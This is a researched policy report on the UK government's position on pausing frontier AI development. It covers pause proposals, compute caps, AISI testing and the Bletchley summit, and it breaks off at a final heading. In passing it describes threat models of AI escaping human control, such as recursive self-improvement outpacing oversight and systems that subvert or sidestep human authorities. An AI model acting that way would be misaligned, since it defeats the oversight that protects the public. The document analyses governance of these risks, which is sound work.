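# The United Kingdom government's stance on pausing frontier AI development

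## What a pause would mean and who speaks for the government

As of December 2026, the British government does not support a pause on developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models), and no British statute provides for one. It has also declined to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Ministers want an international agreement that keeps humans in control of AI while companies continue to build it.

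People who call for a pause mostly argue that AI could advance too quickly to control. AI companies already use AI to help build their next models. If AI systems did that work with little or no human involvement (recursive self-improvement), their abilities could grow faster than anyone's means of controlling them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham takes this danger seriously. On 30 November, he told the chairs of the House of Commons committees that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not include a halt among the four "guardrails" he wants other countries to accept: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Around the same time, Conservative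 MP David Reed asked whether the Foreign Secretary had discussed with Washington proposals to let the US government halt AI development temporarily. Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore replied on 3 December, neither supporting nor opposing such powers (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*).

### Four proposals

The word "pause" covers at least four proposals, and a government can reject one while accepting another.

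A fixed-term pause stops the training of models above some level of capability for a set time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A company can also do something similar on its own. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, said on 30 November 2026 that the company was delaying the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026). Reed, in a question to the Foreign Office, described the same decision as a pause in the model's *release*. The difference matters because a developer can hold a model back from the public and still use it to build the next one. To impose a training pause, a government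 would have to define the level, find out who was training above it, order them to stop and check that they had. It would also need a plan for using the extra months. Researchers could go on improving their methods and companies could go on buying chips, so developers would quickly make up some of the lost time once training resumed.

A ban on superintelligence has no end date, and its target does not exist yet. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill (a bill from an MP or peer who is not a minister) for such a ban in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence by the serious damage a system could do to national security by subverting or sidestepping human authorities (Mondaq, 2026). Nobody can test an unbuilt system for this, so enforcement has to start earlier, with what the bill calls "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to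 such a system. Officials would have to decide which of today's chips, models and research methods count. A broad list would make the ban work much like a pause. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed both a ban on superintelligence and a wider moratorium that would last until the country has safety regulations.

A conditional halt is a commitment to stop developing or releasing a model if its risks pass a set threshold and the developer cannot reduce them, so it requires no immediate stop. Sixteen companies made this kind of commitment at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and were to set their own thresholds. To turn it into law, a government would need to set the thresholds, put evaluators inside the companies early enough for their results to influence decisions, and give somebody the power to order a stop based on those results. Britain has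 evaluators at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that has tested frontier models since 2023, but it has no statutory thresholds and has given nobody the power to order a stop. Burnham's proposal for independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs" in Byrne's transcription, would produce the evidence a conditional halt depends on but would not oblige anyone to act on it.

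A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, proposed one in *Time* magazine in March 2023. His cap would apply to all developers, and governments would lower it as training methods became more efficient. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the models remain legal.

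Computing power has the advantage that a regulator can estimate it before training begins. For a common type of model the rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector could check the declared figure against the number of chips in use, their speed and the length of the run. This would require a register of large data centres and a right of entry, in every country with enough chips to matter. The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat objected to legislating at all in an interview that appears in LBC's *Angela Rayner ‘pleased’ AI companies talking about threats*: "we can't pass laws against mathematics". Against a compute cap the objection is weak, since frontier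 training takes buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and laws reach those easily enough. The better objection is that computing power is an imperfect proxy. Developers can get more from a model after its main training run, or by letting it work longer on each problem, and a cap on training touches neither.

Some of the best-known appeals of 2026 fall outside all four. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wanted a pause to be possible, which is a smaller request than asking for one. In September, British peers proposed an emergency shutdown power that would let ministers switch off a system already running but would not affect the training of new ones.

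### What Britain could halt by itself

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence to MPs on 13 October 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Of the four, only Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain. It began as a London company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its London researchers do important work on Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, but other Gemini teams work in the United States, and Google trains the models on its own chips in data centres that are mostly abroad.

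Computing power is further out of the government's reach than the researchers are. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. That left about 10 per cent for all other countries, so Britain's share was almost certainly no more than a few per cent. The figures date from early 2025 and cover just part of the world's capacity, so they are only a guide to proportions.

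A British order to stop training would apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London and to any large training run in a British data centre. Losing its London teams would hurt Google, but it could move much of their work to California, and its American competitors would continue training.

On 11 September a government spokesperson rejected the shutdown power, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop others from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). The argument is right about Britain acting alone. It has much less bearing on whether Britain should argue for a pause that several countries adopt together, because the purpose of a joint pause is to deal with development elsewhere. It also doesn't justify leaving the British part of the industry without a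 legal means of slowing or stopping it.

Britain has ways to influence AI development, though most are weaker than an order to stop. Parliament can legislate for companies and data centres in Britain. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under tougher security rules and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill is meant to defend against attacks and would not limit what anyone trains, but a compute cap would also have to impose duties on these operators.

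Ministers could also ask Parliament to make access to the British market depend on safety conditions. Large firms and public bodies would probably comply. A developer that disliked the terms could delay its British launch, to the detriment of both itself and British users, and keep training in the meantime. Such conditions would therefore work better for getting a test done before release than for stopping research.

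For now, testing depends on developers' consent. The *Financial Times* reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the previous week. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can work with AISI voluntarily and still withhold a model. AISI is still an asset. The Associated Press, in the report carried by WSOC-TV, put the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

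Britain's remaining option is diplomacy. Foreign Office minister Lord Wood said in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Britain chairs an international network of AI testing bodies whose members include the United States, the European Union and France. Britain also takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, when Burnham hopes to secure the signing of an AI agreement called the Manchester Compact. AI minister Kanishka Narayan was in Delhi in early December to work on shared technical standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. The United States is the obvious difficulty, because most of the chips are there and President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

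Narayan draws a different lesson from Britain's weak position. LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reports that, when asked about human extinction on 2 December, he said he was "incredibly worried" and argued that Britain could reduce the risks in the long run only "if you build this stuff here". His argument has some merit, because a country with more laboratories and data centres has more to regulate. But it also has more to lose by regulating them, and the extra influence does little for safety unless ministers are prepared to use it.

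### What a statement commits the government to

Only law could impose a pause on an unwilling company. Everything else a government says about AI binds it politically, to varying degrees.

A white paper sets out policy, often for consultation, and ministers may change or drop it. The March 2023 white paper on AI gave existing regulators principles to follow but no new legal powers. The King's Speech, which the government writes and the monarch reads at the opening of a parliamentary session, lists the bills that ministers intend to introduce. Failing to introduce one is embarrassing but lawful. In 2024 Labour promised legislation on the most powerful models, but in autumn 2026 Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that no dedicated AI bill had yet appeared.

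Statements to Parliament carry more weight than statements to the press because the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules of conduct for ministers, requires them to tell Parliament the truth and correct mistakes promptly. A written answer, a minister's formal published reply to an MP or peer, is therefore good evidence of the policy on that day, but it does not guarantee that the policy will last. Written ministerial statements have the same standing and sometimes announce funding. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 7 September that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents with AI agents. Since *Pepper v Hart* in 1992, if an Act is ambiguous, courts may also consult clear statements that the minister promoting the bill made in debate, but this does not apply when a minister refuses to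 legislate, since there is no Act to interpret.

By convention the government must answer a select committee's report within two months, but it is free to disagree. Letters to committees follow even looser rules. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee, on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That wording did not rule out a pause or commit ministers to one. Less than two weeks earlier, the government had rejected the shutdown power, and Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported its view that Sobel's bill was not the right approach.

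A spokesperson's statement is still weaker evidence, since no named minister has to defend the wording in Parliament, although spokespeople have given the bluntest refusals. Broadcast interviews are worded more loosely than any of these sources. When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, the Housing Secretary, Angela Rayner, told Sky News she was pleased that companies were "talking about the threats as well as the opportunities", according to LBC. Her remark did not commit the government to anything new.

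Serving ministers share collective responsibility, so an answer from the Foreign Office counts as the position of the whole government. Former ministers, however senior, do not speak for the government. NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026) reports that Rishi Sunak, prime minister until 2024 and now an adviser to Anthropic, said in September that "governments should listen" when laboratories ask for speed limits. He made no such statement on the government's behalf while in office. The letter asking Burnham to support a superintelligence ban also came from outside the government, although 15 former ministers signed it, according to Stan.

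Responsibility for AI also moved in 2026 from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had led on it since 2023. By 4 September, Narayan was attending Cabinet and held his post in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to a Commons committee chair's letter of that date in House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Burnham later said he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). On 30 November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

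| Prime minister | Lead minister on AI at Cabinet level | Junior minister for AI | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak, October 2022 to July 2024 | Michelle Donelan, from February 2023 (Chloe Smith during her maternity leave in 2023) | Viscount Camrose, from March 2023 | DSIT |
| Keir Starmer, July 2024 to summer 2026 | Peter Kyle; Liz Kendall from September 2025 | Feryal Clark; Kanishka Narayan from September 2025 | DSIT |
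| Andy Burnham, since summer 2026 | Kanishka Narayan, Minister of State attending Cabinet | – | Cabinet Office; Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

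## From the pause letter to Sunak's extinction warning, March to October 2023

Ministers published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, the same day the press reported the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking AI companies to pause. The government had therefore settled on a different approach before anyone in Parliament could ask about the letter.

### The letter and the white paper

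The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The halt was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Work on existing systems could continue while laboratories and independent experts wrote shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them.

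The signatories asked for a pause because they thought that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks will be manageable. This view puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that its next model is safe before training it.

Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause, and the signatories did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring a system's power by the amount of computation in its training run. It also conceded that setting up proper regulation would take longer than six months, so the pause would have ended with most of that work undone unless it was extended.

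By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes the heads of Stability AI and Conjecture, both London AI companies, and three research scientists at DeepMind.

The UK Government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. There would be no new AI regulator. Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Financial Conduct Authority for banking, would apply the principles in their own fields. The principles would have no legal force at first. Ministers expected to later require regulators by law to "have due regard" to them, but would drop the idea if the system worked without such a duty. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary,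 wrote in the foreword that legislating too early would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses".

This design left no place for a pause. Ministers chose to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, reasoning that a chatbot poses different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice. That is sensible for harms that arise in use, but a company training a larger model is not yet using it for anything, so a sector regulator has no reason to step in. The government acknowledged part of this problem, conceding that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. It still judged it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on them.

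In a box on risk assessment, the government gave existential risk as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk and planned for a central unit to monitor it. It also warned there that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk". A few pages later, it raised the possibility of making developers report models above a certain size, measured by computing power, and asked consultees for their views on computing power as a tool of governance. A reporting duty is much weaker than a pause, but a government would need something like it to impose one.

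### How ministers replied

An MP and a peer asked questions about the letter on 30 March, and both received replies on 17 April. In the technology department's answer, published by UK Parliament, the minister Paul Scully noted that people had questioned some of the signatures and that researchers whose work the letter cited had apparently raised concerns. He also noted that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". He described the white paper's plan for a central risk unit as "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter, but did not say whether he supported or opposed a pause.

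Scully's point about signatures was accurate but out of date. The organisers had admitted on 31 March that someone had maliciously added false names, and said they had since checked those at the top of the list. Forged signatures also have no bearing on whether a pause is a good idea. His remark about targeting is true only in the narrow sense that the letter names no government, since it does call on governments to step in if companies refuse. Scully also praised DeepMind for responsible innovation, without mentioning that some of its scientists had signed the letter.

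The peer had asked the Foreign Office what plans it had to work with partners on the UN Security Council for a six-month pause. The reply, also on the UK Parliament website, repeated the line about targeting and welcomed international collaboration in general terms, but offered no plan.

Tom Tugendhat, then Security Minister, was the first to argue against stopping, in a speech at a cyber security conference in Belfast that the government published on 20 April as *Security Minister CYBERUK speech*. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability in every area, looked "more open and more possible", and that its implications were hard to overstate. He warned of cheaper cyberattacks, fraud, deepfakes and future systems that could code weapons. He understood why people wanted a complete halt, but argued that "the genie won't go back in the bottle", any more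 than Parliament could write laws against maths. He quoted Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb, as saying that technology happens because it is possible.

He then turned to rival states, citing Vladimir Putin's claim that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and China's vast data and fierce determination. He argued that Britain was one of the few liberal democracies that could credibly help to lead the field, and that staying ahead would take investment. Efforts should therefore go into alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, rather than into a "King Canute like attempt to stop the inevitable".

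The genie argument does not answer the letter. The signatories wanted to stop the training of models that did not yet exist, and they expressly ruled out a halt to AI development in general. The argument does hold for published methods and for models that people have already copied, which nobody can withdraw. The comparison with maths, which Tugendhat was still making in 2026, was also weak in 2023. His own government had written three weeks before the speech that computing power was "much easier to assess and govern" than data or talent. City AM's *'Genie won't go back in the bottle' on artificial intelligence*, a report of the speech, mentioned that Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT over privacy. Italy was applying a law to AI, although the order affected the use of a model and not its training.

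Tugendhat's point about rivals is more serious. He never said explicitly that a pause would let Russia or China overtake, though City AM took the speech that way and it is hard to read it otherwise. The letter's organisers replied in their FAQs that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That was surely right about Russia and probably right about China. But it doesn't help much with a longer pause, which by their own account the work would have needed. If Western companies alone had stopped for years, their lead would have shrunk. The signatories wanted "all key actors" included, which would solve the problem if Beijing agreed. They had no plan for getting it to agree, and Tugendhat did not consider trying.

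Near the end of the speech, Tugendhat said it was essential that "by the time we reach the development of AGI" people should be confident of controlling it. The letter's signatories made the same confidence a condition for building the next system. Tugendhat instead assumed that AGI would arrive and hoped that safety research would finish first, but he proposed no way to hold back development if the research took longer.

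### A change of tone

Discussion of AI within government was already shifting. On 18 April the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, briefed the Cabinet on AI, according to LBC's *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks* (2023), although Downing Street gave few details of the risks he described. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats, according to their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), and Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together*. The remedies they discussed were international collaboration and voluntary steps by the companies. A commenter on *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism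 Forum, pointed out that the phrase "existential threats" came from the statement and was not a quotation from Sunak.

Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed it, including all three of Sunak's guests. Because the statement contained no policy, the head of a company could sign it and go on training models, and a prime minister could quote it without taking a position on a pause, as Sunak did in October.

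Formal answers to Parliament changed less. In an answer of 22 May, Viscount Camrose, the junior minister for AI, referred a peer to the white paper (UK Parliament). The peer had asked about the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had recently left Google, that companies were introducing AI before anyone could fully assess the risks. On 30 June Scully also pointed to the white paper when an MP asked whether the government would regulate AI research as well as the use of AI (UK Parliament). Earlier that month, Scully had told a conference that badly managed AI could create "dystopia", but he did not want people to dwell only on a "Terminator-style scenario" (LBC, *AI has potential to create 'dystopia or utopia', minister says*, 2023). When Sunak opened London Tech Week, his concern was that Britain should act quickly to remain one of the world's technology capitals (Sunak,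 *PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023).

Others saw that the white paper no longer matched the warnings. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, broadly welcomed it, but its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) noted that concern about society-wide risks had grown since March. In the Lords on 26 June, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked how Camrose could reconcile a "tentative and voluntary" approach with the Prime Minister's talk of an existential threat, and whether a "screeching U-turn" was coming. Camrose replied that the government wanted to stay agile and to avoid duplicating regulators' work or singling out fast-changing technologies. According to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 26th June 2023* (2023), he also agreed with the former Home Secretary Lord Reid that failing to take due account of the risks would make Reid's scenario of an uncontrollable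 machine without empathy a reality. He drew no conclusion from this about the speed of development. When Lord Harries suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for monitoring advanced AI, Camrose talked about China and did not answer the suggestion.

The government committed money and people to AI ahead of legislation. In the white paper, ministers had described a Foundation Model Taskforce that would build up British capability in large general-purpose models and secure their benefits. On 24 July Camrose told peers that the Taskforce had £100 million of initial funding and that its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, would report directly to Sunak and the Technology Secretary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th July 2023* (2023). In the same debate, he put the government's spending on computing power for AI and other research at £900 million. In April,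 Hogarth had written an essay in the *Financial Times* urging companies to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI". He introduced himself to a Lords committee on 12 September as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a UK Parliament transcript, and by October Sunak was presenting the £100 million as spending on AI safety. The Taskforce could study models but had no legal power over the companies that made them.

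The six months the letter's signatories had asked for ended on 22 September, and no laboratory had paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he thought were stuck in a "race to the bottom". He and other signatories were by then calling for regulation, in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

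### Sunak's speech of 26 October

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London a week before he hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The government published a set of risk papers with the speech, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. In their response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers later described the papers as the first assessment of their kind by any government. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, judged that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems.

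*Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) starts with the dangers. Sunak said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and could help terrorists and criminals. "In the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction statement, then softened it by saying that people need not lose sleep over this now and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many leading developers were themselves giving the warning.

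Sunak then explained why the companies could not be left to deal with the problem. He said they were the only people testing their models, did not always understand what those models might become capable of, and were competing to build the best ones fastest. He said they should not be "marking their own homework". At this point, a listener might have expected him to announce a regulator.

Sunak said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." He argued that a British government should presume in favour of innovation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". The government therefore planned to examine the models itself. It already had the Taskforce, and Sunak now announced an AI Safety Institute to test new types of AI. His long-term aim was for countries and companies to make sure that systems were safe "before they are released".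 He did not say whether companies should be free to train them in the meantime, and he mentioned neither the letter nor a pause.

Coverage concentrated on the warning, although the refusal to legislate was the part with practical consequences for developers. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) took its headline from the extinction passage. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that the government was still too focused on speculative catastrophes and neglected harms AI was already causing.

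### Why "we don't understand it" can also mean "stop"

The letter's signatories had started from the same premise as Sunak. They wrote that AI companies were racing to build minds that no one, "not even their creators", could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and concluded that training should stop until someone could. Sunak also wanted to learn more about the models, but concluded that the state should test them while training continued.

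Sunak's conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that no model trained while the testers were catching up would do serious damage that a later law could not undo. This assumption held for the six months in the letter, since no model from that period came close to causing a catastrophe. A pause would also have delayed useful products. Supporters of a pause can answer that they wanted rules in place before dangerous systems arrived, and that a series of harmless models does not achieve that. Britain still had no law on frontier AI at the end of 2026.

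Testing alongside development also has an advantage, because researchers can only measure the abilities of models that exist. If development had halted at the level of GPT-4, the Taskforce would have learned little about its successors. It could still have studied GPT-4, though, and the government had admitted in the white paper that researchers did not agree on how such models worked or even on the extent of their capabilities.

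Sunak's question about writing laws is strongest as an objection to detailed ones. If Parliament had prescribed particular safety tests in 2023, many would have been out of date within a year or two. But some useful laws require very little understanding of how a model works. Parliament could have required companies to register large training runs, similar to a measure the white paper had raised for consultation. It could have given state testers a right to see a model before release, or allowed a minister to delay a release until they finished testing. Sunak boasted that companies had "trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", but they gave that access voluntarily and could withdraw it. A government worried about companies assessing the safety of their own models had good reason to make it compulsory.

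In its response to the white paper, the charitable foundation Carnegie UK (2024) objected to gathering evidence before acting. Developers update software almost continuously, so it is hard to collect evidence quickly enough by traditional methods. Carnegie UK preferred the precautionary principle, under which a government acts against a serious potential harm before the proof is complete. That principle does not by itself settle whether to pause, because delay can also do serious harm, for instance by holding up medical research. Whether a pause is worth it depends on how much it would lower the chance of disaster, and in 2023 neither ministers nor the letter's signatories had a good estimate of that.

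The letter's organisers cited recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, as a precedent for pausing. Scientists halted some experiments because they did not know the hazards, and at the Asilomar conference in 1975 they agreed rules for resuming. Stopping was easier for them than it would be for companies in a commercial race, because they were few and mostly publicly funded. The Labour peer Lord Hunt later offered a British precedent in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The philosopher Mary Warnock, whose committee proposed the legal limits on embryo research in 1984, settled the moral question before the technology arrived, and Hunt credited her framework with giving Britain a competitive advantage. Warnock had to decide what society should permit, not estimate whether a machine was dangerous, but her example still counts against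 Sunak's suggestion that sensible law has to wait for full understanding.

"Fully" is the most troublesome word in Sunak's question because he told the same audience that every new wave of AI would be more advanced than the last, so the testers would always have something new to learn. He did not say how much they would need to know before ministers legislated, or what finding would make him ask a company to stop. He also refused on principle to rush, so better knowledge would not necessarily have brought a law closer. Camrose still gave the same reason in 2024, when he opposed a peer's bill on AI regulation. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *'Deeper understanding' of AI risks is needed before new laws*, he said the government had not ruled out new law but had to "continue to build the understanding" first.

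## Testing instead of a moratorium: Bletchley and Seoul, 2023 to 2024

On 1 and 2 November 2023, a week after his speech at the Royal Society, Sunak hosted a summit of about 150 ministers, company heads, researchers and campaigners at Bletchley Park. One group discussed a pause on the first day, and by the end of the second a smaller set of governments and companies had agreed on testing new models before release.

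### What the countries signed

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Such harm could come from people misusing a model or from developers failing to keep it in line with human intentions. The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also admitted that nobody fully understood these models' abilities, which made them hard to predict.

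Getting Washington and Beijing to sign the same warning was a diplomatic achievement, but the signatories promised little action. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that could differ from country to country, and they recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. They set no limit on capabilities or computing power, did not mention a pause, and accepted no duty to stop a company from doing anything. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative, told MPs on 8 November that the Declaration was a communiqué, not a treaty, and created no formal obligations (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023)).

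### How the pause dropped out

The main papers from the summit mention a pause once, in the notes of a first-day session on losing control of AI, which Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired. The participants thought that current systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future systems. They concluded that it might therefore be suitable to place greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", so that people could enjoy the existing benefits of AI while safety research continued. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which collects the notes, also records the group's reservation that such a measure would work only if governments could prevent "bad actors" from getting round it.

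Donelan chaired another session that day, on how companies should build more capable models. Her group recorded a continuing debate about how far to go, "or whether capability scaling is inevitable", and agreed only on the need to prepare for the risks. It also concluded that company policies did not remove the need for governments to set standards and regulate. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), Ana Valdivia, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, read the day's notes as a strong case for regulation in Britain and contrasted them with Sunak's view that legislation was premature.

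These notes are not evidence that Britain favoured a pause. The government published them as chair of the summit and said they were not a British policy document. The sessions were also closed, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed a pause or how many people agreed.

The record doesn't mention a pause after the first day. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight "more ambitious policies" for future summits, and a pause is not one of them. The notes of the second day's ministerial sessions, in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), don't mention one either. Nobody rejected the idea in writing or explained why it was no longer mentioned. The only objection on record is the one about bad actors. That is a good reason not to announce a pause before anyone can enforce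 it, but also to start working on enforcement, such as ways to detect large training runs. The governments at Bletchley could have commissioned that work without committing to a pause. Instead, they commissioned a scientific report on the risks, which the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio would lead.

Two of the eight policies came close to what the pause letter's signatories wanted. Under the first, governments would in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, and the model would have to pass through "gates" before deployment. The letter also put the burden of proof on developers, but under this policy a company would still be free to train the model. Under the second, governments would test models early in training, when there would still be time to stop. Several participants also thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal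 basis. The summit left all of this for later meetings in South Korea and France.

### Testing before release

The agreement on testing came from a separate session on 2 November. Ten countries and the European Union took part, with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China was not invited. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had always planned the session for countries with a history of security cooperation, and that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. Leaving China out made sense for tests that touch on national security, but it meant that the summit's most practical measure did not cover the country Donelan ranked second in the world in AI. The agreement therefore did not show whether Beijing would accept any limits.

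The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test next-generation models for dangers to national security, safety and society, both before and after release (UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023)). Governments acknowledged that they had a growing role in ensuring external evaluation of models developed in their countries. Much of that responsibility fell to the US government, since American companies developed most of the leading models. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but no participant committed to withholding a model that performed badly.

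Clifford explained to the committee why the state should test AI models. OpenAI finished building GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for six months, mostly with its own staff. He thought this was responsible but saw two weaknesses in relying on it. Private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. OpenAI had also been able to wait because it had no significant competitor, but its next model would face heavy commercial pressure for an early release. He expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times the investment of GPT-4, which was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train.

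His point about competition also counts against a voluntary scheme, because a company that cuts short its own tests to beat a rival will be just as impatient with the government's. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked about access to models, Clifford conceded that the agreement was not a law and that the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". He added that they had entered it in good faith.

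To do the testing, the government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It would evaluate models, do its own research and share information with other countries. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told the committee that the government had committed £100 million over that financial year and the next, and would keep up that level of funding until the end of the decade.

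AISI had to negotiate access with each company separately. Three leading laboratories had promised it access in the summer of 2023, but lawyers were still working through the commercial and security terms in November. Under these arrangements, developers would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of a model. AISI asked to use each model in the form that the public would get. It would test a chatbot as a chatbot, and if customers could retrain a model on their own data, it would test the model in that form too. It did not ask for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

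This kind of access helps in deciding whether to release a model, but it could not replace a training pause even if every company cooperated fully, because most of the training is already done by the time a model is ready for any form of public release.

AISI also had no power to stop a release. It was part of Donelan's department, not a regulator, and ministers had not asked Parliament to give anyone such a power. They thought government mainly lacked knowledge. Mian told the committee that existing regulators could deal with most uses of AI. "The gap has been on the safety side", he said, which was why the government was investing so heavily in testing. But this expertise did not give AISI the authority of a body like Britain's medicines regulator, which employs scientists to judge whether a drug is safe and can also refuse to license it.

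There was a reasonable case for starting without that authority. The science of testing was immature in 2023, and a body with no agreed tests would have made poor decisions about what to allow. Companies might also speak more openly to researchers than to officials who could block their products. This case weakens as the tests improve, and it is weakest for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Clifford told the MPs that critics of open release call it irreversible, and two of the companies at the testing session, Meta and Mistral, released models this way. If AISI found a serious danger in one of these models after its release, nobody could recall the copies.

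### "We do not have a year to wait"

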